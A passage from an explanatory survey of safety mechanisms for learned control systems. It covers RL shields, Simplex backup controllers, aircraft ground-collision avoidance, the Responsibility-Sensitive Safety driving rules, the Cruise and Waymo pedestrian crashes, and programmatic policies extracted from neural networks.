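Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this problem has no perfect solution. In essence, their example sends an agent to room A or room B with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the probability of harm must not exceed 50%. A policy that picks the disastrous action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that picks it in both is not. When the agent is in room A and about to pick the disastrous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room B. To guarantee the limit, the shield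 must forbid the disastrous action in at least one room, and it then interferes with the acceptable policy that picks that action only there.

No shield can guarantee a probability limit without interfering with some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues tested a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about unobserved paths, and found that it allowed the same actions as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. They also built shields that start out strict and add permissions as they encounter new situations. These keep the guarantee and block much less, but can require a large record of past situations.

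### Finer grids, changing rules and unreliable sensors

Most shield tools need a finite list of states, so engineers divide continuous quantities such as position and speed into a grid of cells. With 20 cells for each quantity, two quantities give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, cite this growth as a reason to avoid grids. One alternative is a barrier certificate, a function that is low at every starting state, high at every unsafe one, and never increases as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, but failing to find one doesn't show whether the system is safe. Samari and colleagues also point out that accurate models of a system are often unavailable, and that existing models tend to be either too simple or too complicated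 to use.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues avoided the full list by computing the shield during operation, and only for situations the agent could reach soon. In a two-player version of Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. An earlier project took about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a comparable map, looking only ten steps ahead. But the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, the agent needs to be able to wait if the computation is late, and the shield doesn't account for any danger beyond those steps.

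A shield also takes time to run. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and picked the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification tool found inputs on which each could hit a wall. A shield for continuous states removed the collisions, which had occurred at rates of 0.2 to 0.6%. It overrode only 5 to 11% of actions but had to check all of them, which multiplied the running time by 31 to 40. To reduce this overhead, the team proved in advance that the network is safe in certain regions and switched the shield off there.

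Safety rules can also change while a system is running, as when a robot exploring an unknown building discovers new obstacles that change which positions are safe. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi, Mallik and colleagues divided the area around a simulated robot into a grid of cells, with 400 cells in the coarsest grid. They computed one shield per cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle, because preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would have meant solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games even on the coarsest grid. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then removes any that lead to a dead end.

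Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update during operation took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch. That is still slow for the simulated robot, which moves every tenth of a second. The shield treats everything beyond sensor range as a wall, to account for obstacles the robot hasn't yet detected. If the new shield has no safe action after the robot moves and updates its view, the robot keeps using the old shield until a new one works. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move.

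Sometimes no shield exists. For example, if the water-tank valve had to keep each setting for a minute, opening it could add 120 litres and keeping it closed would eventually empty the tank, so the algorithm would remove every state. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces a short explanation in such cases, so that engineers can see which demands conflict.

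All these shields take the current state as given. If a camera and a neural network supply the state, it may be wrong, and the shield may then allow an unsafe action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests one solution on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The perception component returns a set of possible positions, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows an action only if it would be allowed at every position in the set. The probability comes from test data, and Scarbro and Mangal (2026) object in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that it may not hold in operation, because a different controller takes the aircraft to different places and changes the mix of images.

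For their own shield, they use labelled images to estimate a range for how often the network gives each answer at each true position. The shield tracks every probability distribution over the aircraft's position that fits the readings so far, and allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under all of them. This still works when the aircraft visits a different mix of places, but not if fog pushes the error rates outside the estimated ranges. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models they tried. A faster version, which checks only a sample of the possibilities, could handle larger models but has no guarantee.

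### Backup controllers and the last moment to recover

The other design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that operators could install new control software without trusting it. It combines an advanced controller that normally runs the system, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. It does not require solving a game over all states.

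The switching rule allows an action only if the backup controller could still recover afterward. Suppose engineers have proved that the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely once it is inside a region R. Before each action, the monitor predicts the resulting state and simulates the backup controller from there for up to N steps. If the simulated path reaches R without entering an unsafe state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. This is safe because the current state passed the same test one step earlier, so the backup can still reach R safely from it.

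The monitor needs to simulate only one path per step (or a bundle of paths, if there are disturbances), which takes much less computation than a grid when there are many quantities to track. However, Simplex interferes more with the learned policy. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, a shield lets the learner choose any safe action, whereas Simplex imposes the backup controller's. Simplex also blocks an action if the backup's manoeuvre would not have worked afterwards, even when some other manoeuvre would have.

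The prediction requires a model, which engineers sometimes have to learn from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction. A state passes if the backup controller can bring the system back to its safe region with high probability. The design is therefore usable without exact equations of motion, but its trusted base includes a trained component.

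### Fighter aircraft

The best-known system of this type protects a human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Its backup manoeuvre is always to roll upright and then pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The computer repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would take from the aircraft's present position and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes control only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

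A rough calculation gives an idea of how late this is. Take an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second. With gravity taking up about 1 g of the pull, the path curves with a radius of roughly

v² / 4g = 250² / 39 ≈ 1,600 metres

and the aircraft loses 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres before it levels out. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 metres. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 340 metres above the ground, plus the margin. If it acted three seconds earlier, it would take over 375 metres higher, and pilots who train at low level would trigger it all the time.

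The designers took these nuisance activations seriously because pilots switch off a system that interrupts them. Their first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system acts later than an attentive pilot normally would, and the pilot can override it.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. Although such counts usually leave room for doubt about what would have happened otherwise, some of these cases leave very little. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. The system only protects against hitting what is on its map, so it does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

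In December 2022, programs trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A for the first time. The aircraft is a two-seat F-16 modified so that other software can fly it. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the project. By September 2023, after 21 test flights, the programs had fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, at distances down to 2,000 feet.

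Much of the X-62A's protection remained hand-written. The learned program chose the manoeuvres, but conventional flight-control software moved the control surfaces. If the aircraft exceeded fixed limits, the system would disconnect the program and return control to the safety pilots on board. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to switch the program off during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs. Because two pilots were ready to take over, the flights also cannot show that the hand-written limits would have been enough by themselves.

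Auto GCAS has an easier task than many monitors because terrain does not move and the danger follows from geometry. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a monitor for a neural network that detects pedestrians, where the main evidence of danger is the network's own output. They wrote a rule in temporal logic, which a tool turned into code. The rule requires that, while a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the network detect them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

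In 100 simulated scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these. In the other two, the network labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. Checking that rule requires a record of what each object really is, which a simulator has but a car on the road does not, so these errors look harder to catch than Yang and Wang suggest.

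The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which Yang and Wang calculate is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If each alarm triggers an emergency stop, a rate anywhere near that would be unacceptable, and ruling it out would take many thousands of scenes.

### Do overrides make a policy timid or dependent?

A common worry about shields is that they make agents achieve less, and strict shields can do this. In the Snake experiments, a shield that blocked any action with more than a 1% risk sometimes kept the snake away from apples, and its opponent got to its own apples first. In simulations by Corsi and colleagues, a robot sometimes got stuck, with safe actions available but no way to make progress. They describe this as a known issue with shields and have not solved it.

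Könighofer and colleagues trained one group of snake agents with rewards that encouraged risky attacks. All the agents trained with a shield learned to win by cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples at a safe distance. This makes sense because the shield had removed the usual penalty for getting close.

The worry about dependence is better founded. Könighofer and colleagues had the same agents each play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

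| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained with one won 172 fewer games than the agent that had trained without one. It had never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented, so it had no reason to avoid them. Penalizing blocked actions closed less than half of the gap. When tested with a shield, the four agents did about equally well, and the differences between them are small enough to be chance.

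The usual reply is to leave the shield on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that this is necessary when the shield works by replacing unsafe choices, and Könighofer and colleagues reached the same conclusion. This is reasonable as long as the shield works, but if its model is wrong or its sensors fail, a policy trained with it may be worse at avoiding danger than one that never had a shield.

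Adding the shield only after training may reduce this risk. The agent in the table that trained without a shield and received one afterwards won 913 games, about as many as the others, and it was by far the best when the shield was missing. This approach may be better where training takes place in a simulator and crashes do no harm, but a robot that has to learn in a real factory doesn't have that option. The evidence comes from a single computer game, and results may differ on other tasks.

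## Driving rules that depend on learned perception

The ground-collision system on the F-16 compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. A car has no such map of other road users, so it has to detect them as it drives, usually with trained neural networks. Any rule about keeping clear of them then depends on the networks' output. If that output is wrong, the car can hit someone even when the rule is exact, proved and correctly programmed.

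### A formula for following distance

The best-known rules of this type are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. They should also be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

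Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules because test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers assume society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. Confirming that rate takes at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and the count starts again whenever the planning software changes.

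The rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | Hardest acceleration the rear car might apply during the response time |
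| b_min | Weakest braking the rear car will apply after that |
| b_max | Hardest braking the front car might apply |

The formula describes the worst case that the rule allows for, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes gently. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's stopping distance, because the rear car has that extra distance in which to stop.

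Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

which is slightly more than the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend.

### What the rule proves

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. While the gap is larger than d_min, the cars are not touching. When the gap shrinks to d_min, the rear car has the response time ρ to react, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The distance d_min is calculated so that the car stops in time. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a collision and the next starts from a safe gap, so the same argument covers every episode.

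When many cars are nearby, the software calculates a separate acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. This is possible because the rules never require a car to speed up for one neighbour while braking for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions partly because this keeps the computation small. They extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

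The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. It also assumes that the rear car responds within ρ and can brake at b_min. Engineers can choose a lower b_min for ice, but then the car has to recognise ice. The proof takes the speeds and the gap as given.

Even when all this holds, the car may still be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

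### What the gap costs in traffic

Larger gaps mean fewer cars on the road. The table below shows how many cars an hour one lane can carry at 20 m/s if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 m | 2,500 |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
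| Front car might stop dead | 68 m | 980 |

A busy motorway lane with human drivers carries around 2,000 cars an hour, and RSS could raise or lower that number depending on its parameters. A cautious b_max makes the proof apply to more real situations but slows traffic. Because the choice affects all road users, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make it.

Simulations of other following rules also give mixed results. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) simulated cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. With a suitable driving strategy, each additional 1% of such cars raised road capacity by about 0.3%. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) found that one way of controlling automated cars considerably reduced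 capacity until they made up most of the traffic. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) simulated motorway on-ramps and attributed the loss of capacity after a junction mainly to safe following distances and slow merging. None of these models used the RSS formula, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would affect capacity.

### A correct rule with the wrong speed

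Now suppose the perception system reports the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 15 m/s. The rule still requires a gap of 43 metres. With the true speed, the last term of the formula would be 14 instead of 25, and the required gap would be 54 metres. The car is 11 metres too close, even though the rule and its code are correct.

If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule allows for, and the rear car reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule allows for, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 9 m/s (34 km/h). Usually the rear car would brake harder than the minimum and stop in time, but the proof no longer covers the worst case it was meant to cover.

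Engineers can allow for errors of this size by giving the rule the worst-case speed within the error range. If the reading is 20 m/s, give or take 5, the rule uses 15 and the car keeps a gap of 54 metres. If every car did this, the lane in the example would carry about 1,200 cars an hour instead of 1,500. But no margin helps if the network misses a pedestrian, because the software calculates gaps only for objects the network detects.

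Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle perception errors by requiring at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any given object, such as one that uses cameras and one that uses radar. If each makes a dangerous mistake once in about 30,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each subsystem then takes something like 100,000 hours of recorded driving, which is feasible.

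The weak point is the assumption that the two subsystems make mistakes independently. Heavy rain or an oddly shaped load may confuse both at once. Even if that happened in only one hour in a million, joint mistakes would be a thousand times more common than the target allows.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that learned components output more than a label. A perception component that reports a pedestrian should also report how certain it is, what evidence it has, how long the report remains valid and under what conditions it is reliable. When those conditions fail, it should report "unknown". The interface should also define each term, since a network can satisfy a rule while attaching the wrong meaning to its concepts. They would also add a Simplex arrangement, in which a verified controller can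 take over at run time. This advice is sensible, but it is a research agenda, and researchers still have to find out whether a network's stated uncertainty is accurate on an unfamiliar road.

### Learned drivers with rules alongside

Some developers now use a neural network to plan the driving and more conventional software to check the plan. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for Halos, its safety system for self-driving cars, shows two driving systems running in parallel: an end-to-end model, which is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path, and a modular stack, which has separate steps for perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails check the network's plan, and the car's controls receive either the validated plan or a fallback plan.

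The first version of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, has 10 billion parameters, takes in video and writes out its reasoning, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" and classical driving tools among the other parts of the system. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the checks on Alpamayo as independent. Separate code alone would not make them independent. If the checks and the model both rely on cameras blinded by glare, the checks may approve a path through a pedestrian.

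NVIDIA offers third-party assessments of Halos components, an accredited laboratory that inspects partners' systems, and more than 330 research papers as evidence of safety. This evidence concerns how carefully the company and its partners work, but it doesn't include a collision rate or figures on how often the guardrails reject a plan and how often those rejections are correct.

In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its Full Self-Driving software with neural networks trained on video of human driving. The company publishes the average distance its cars travel between collisions. Because a human was supervising for most of those miles, the figures can't show how the software would do alone.

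Waymo's driverless taxis have no such supervisor. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), one struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had come out from behind a stopped vehicle. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human driver in the company's model would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the taxi's impact had roughly four-fifths less energy than the modelled driver's would have had.

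The comparison is good evidence of fast braking, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have passed a school at 17 mph when children were arriving. The RSS rule on poor visibility addresses that kind of question. Waymo credits its system as a whole, so we also can't tell from this case whether a learned planner or a fixed rule did the braking. Comparing companies is even harder because no national rule requires them to report how many miles they drive, as the US insurers' road-safety institute, IIHS, points out.

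### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The most thoroughly documented failure of this kind involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled. On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled towards the side of the road with her still underneath.

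Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembled the sequence below from Exponent's report and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane. The car keeps accelerating. |
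| −5.3 | She leaves the lane. The car has sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph since she stepped into the road. |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her. |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to steer and brake. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its collision detector registers a side impact. |
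| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software start slowing the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

The perception error that led to the dragging was classifying the collision as a side impact. The woman was in front of the car, so close that its own body largely hid her from the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and the software had repeatedly lost track of her in the two seconds before. The error mattered because, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the software made the car stay put or pull over after a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings adds that, because of a map error, the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost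 lane and tried to move over.

The rule was also flawed. Pulling over after a minor side impact with another car is reasonable, since a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But this rule let the car move a twentieth of a second after stopping, based on one uncertain classification, without requiring it to establish where the pedestrian was. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving.

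Correcting either error would have prevented the dragging. If the detector had registered a frontal impact, the existing rule would have kept the car where it was. A stricter rule would have prevented the dragging even with the faulty detector. Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it is unambiguous where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. The car had enough information to apply such a rule because, although it no longer recognised a pedestrian, it had braked for something in the road ahead that might be a vulnerable road user.

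Cruise's recall filing describes an update to the collision detection subsystem that would have kept the car stationary, but does not state whether that subsystem was trained. Koopman's remedy seems better than updating the detector, because it would also cover the next collision that the detector gets wrong. It would make the cars less capable, though, since they would block traffic while waiting for permission to move. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design.

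A much cruder check finally stopped the car. Her body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel spun, and the software responded to the mismatch without recognising that anyone was there. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The car also made errors before the impact. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided contact completely if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Earlier, the car tracked her correctly in the crosswalk but sped up towards her, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. An engineer could write that rule as a fixed limit on the learned planner, and in this case perception would have given the limit correct inputs. The car might then have been slower and further back when the Nissan hit her.

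Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. If so, that is a reason for a rule that doesn't depend on tracking her. Cruise commissioned both reports while trying to win back its permits, and Koopman also warns readers to assume that they present the company as favorably as possible.

Cruise estimated that this fault could cause further collisions with a risk of serious injury, at a rate of one every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so road testing could easily have missed the problem. The recall covered 950 vehicles. If each had driven 50,000 miles a year, the estimate would have meant between one such collision every two years and five a year.

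### What became of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, mainly because it believed the company had concealed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, found that staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials the day after the crash. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew of it. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

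In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with the federal road-safety regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A month later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business (Mathews, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). GM then bought the roughly 10% of Cruise that it did not own and began merging the technology with its own driver-assistance systems (American Machinist, *GM Takes Over Cruise, Ends Robotaxi Program*, 2025).

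Popa (2026) reported in June that GM's chief product officer expects the company's work on self-driving personal cars to lead back to robotaxis (*GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). By October, GM was planning to extend "eyes-off" driving, in which the driver need not watch the road, to pickups and SUVs (Compton, 2026, *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*).

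## Programs in place of neural networks as decision-makers

Shields, backup controllers and following-distance rules let a learned policy choose actions and correct it when necessary. Engineers can instead replace the network with a short program that chooses every action, so nothing can bypass the program. This is called a programmatic policy. It may be a few lines of ordinary code or a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action.

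In the video game Pong, a player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. This program plays it, with heights in pixels measured from the top of the screen:

```
def choose(ball_y, ball_dy, paddle_y):
    target = ball_y + 5 * ball_dy
    if target > paddle_y + 4: return "down"
    if target < paddle_y - 4: return "up"
    return "stay"
```

The second line predicts the ball's height five time steps ahead, and the rest moves the paddle towards that height. The program is a simplified version of one that a language model wrote for an experiment in *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026). The model's earlier attempt aimed for the ball's present height, ignored gaps of up to 8 pixels, and lost by 8 points, while the revised program won by 18.

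A reader can see why from an example. If the ball is at 60 and moving down 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at 70, the new program aims for 75 and moves the paddle down, while the old one would have moved it up. A reader can also see that the simplified version wrongly ignores bounces. If the ball is 10 pixels above the bottom wall and falling at that speed, the program aims 5 pixels beyond the wall. Finding the same flaw in a network would take tests or a solver.

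### Copying a trained network

Finding a good program is harder than reading one. Training improves a neural network through many small adjustments, but a small change to a program that drives a car can make the car hit a wall instead of completing laps. Two methods from 2018 partly avoided this difficulty by training a network first and then searching for a program that imitates it.

The first is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

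1. Train a network by reinforcement learning.
2. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it chose.
3. Fit a decision tree to the records.
4. Let the tree play. Its mistakes lead to new situations, so look up what the network would have done in them and add the answers to the records.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the best tree.

An older method, DAGGER, follows the same loop but treats all records alike. VIPER gives each situation s a weight according to how much a mistake there could cost:

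w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the player takes action a and the network chooses every action after that (the collision-avoidance tables used costs instead of rewards). V(s) is the expected reward if the network chooses the current action too, and the minimum is over all actions. If the ball is far away, the best and worst actions might lead to 10.0 and 9.9 points, so the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, they might lead to 10 and 9 points, so the weight is 1 and the tree trains on that situation ten times as often.

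Counting how often a policy disagrees with the best policy can be a badly misleading measure of how well it performs. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy that differs from the best one in a single state earns nothing, while a policy that differs in almost every state earns nearly the full reward.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
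| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses the toy game, whose physics is known exactly. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so copying it into a tree introduced the error. The team added one node, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

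The other proofs are weaker. The proof for the cart covers only ten time steps and uses simplified physics. For Atari Pong, the team had no model of the game's physics, so they measured only how much the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took about 3 seconds per situation. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four situations for a Pong network, and had not finished a fifth after an hour.

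A large tree is easier to verify than to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because a person cannot work through a deep tree, even though a computer can always list the rules that led to an action. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires.

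### Searching a small language

The second method restricts the search to programs that people can read. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated racing car, allowing only programs that switch between PID controllers. These are a standard type of controller that reacts to the present error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change.

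The algorithm first trains a network to drive. It then lists short program templates, adjusts the numbers in each to match the network's actions, and picks the program that drives best. That program drives a lap, and the algorithm records what the network would have done at each point. The algorithm searches similar programs for a closer match and repeats the process until the driving stops improving. When Verma and colleagues removed the restriction to PID controllers, the search ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could finish a lap.

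One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator:

acceleration = 3.97 · e + 0.01 · (sum of the last five e) + 48.79 · (previous engine speed − present engine speed)

where e is the target engine speed minus the present one. The target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The formula uses two of the car's 29 sensors.

The program's laps took 13% longer than the network's on an easy track and 45% longer on a hard one. On four tracks that neither had driven before, the program finished and the network crashed. The program also handled faulty sensors better. When Verma and colleagues blocked readings from its two sensors with a probability of 50%, it drove 1,976 metres on the easy track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

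The proofs were modest. One showed that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command cannot jump by more than a set amount. Others showed that the steering and acceleration commands stay within limits, but the simulator cuts the commands to a narrower range anyway. None showed that the car stays on the track.

### Do programs cope better with new situations?

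For several years, researchers cited results like these as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the racing program had succeeded on new tracks because it drove slowly. They retrained the network with a changed reward:

reward = β · v · cos θ − |v · sin θ| − v · |d|

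where v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. With β = 0.5, speed earns less, so the network learns to drive more carefully.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 |
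| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 |

On Aalborg and its two test tracks, the cautious networks were faster than the program. But training was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap of G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. Of the 13 that learned G-Track-1, 10 could also drive G-Track-2 and 9 could drive E-Road. All 4 Aalborg networks could drive both of their test tracks.

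In another benchmark, called Karel, a simulated robot does small jobs on a grid. In the original comparison, the programs could check only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the neighbouring cells and its own last action. After training on grids of at most 12×12 cells, it scored perfectly on 100×100 grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two.

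On the third benchmark, leaving a parking space, neither the programs nor the networks were clearly better. When the space was tighter than in training, the networks succeeded in 18% of attempts and the programs in 16%. However, two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions, and none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage where a task needs an organised memory. They tested this on a maze with few walls, where the agent has to keep track of the places it has visited. A program search using a language model found breadth-first search, a standard method that works on mazes of any size. A neural network with a memory mostly failed even on the small training maze. This evidence is limited because the program search ran only once, the language model's training data probably included this textbook algorithm, and the program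 assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

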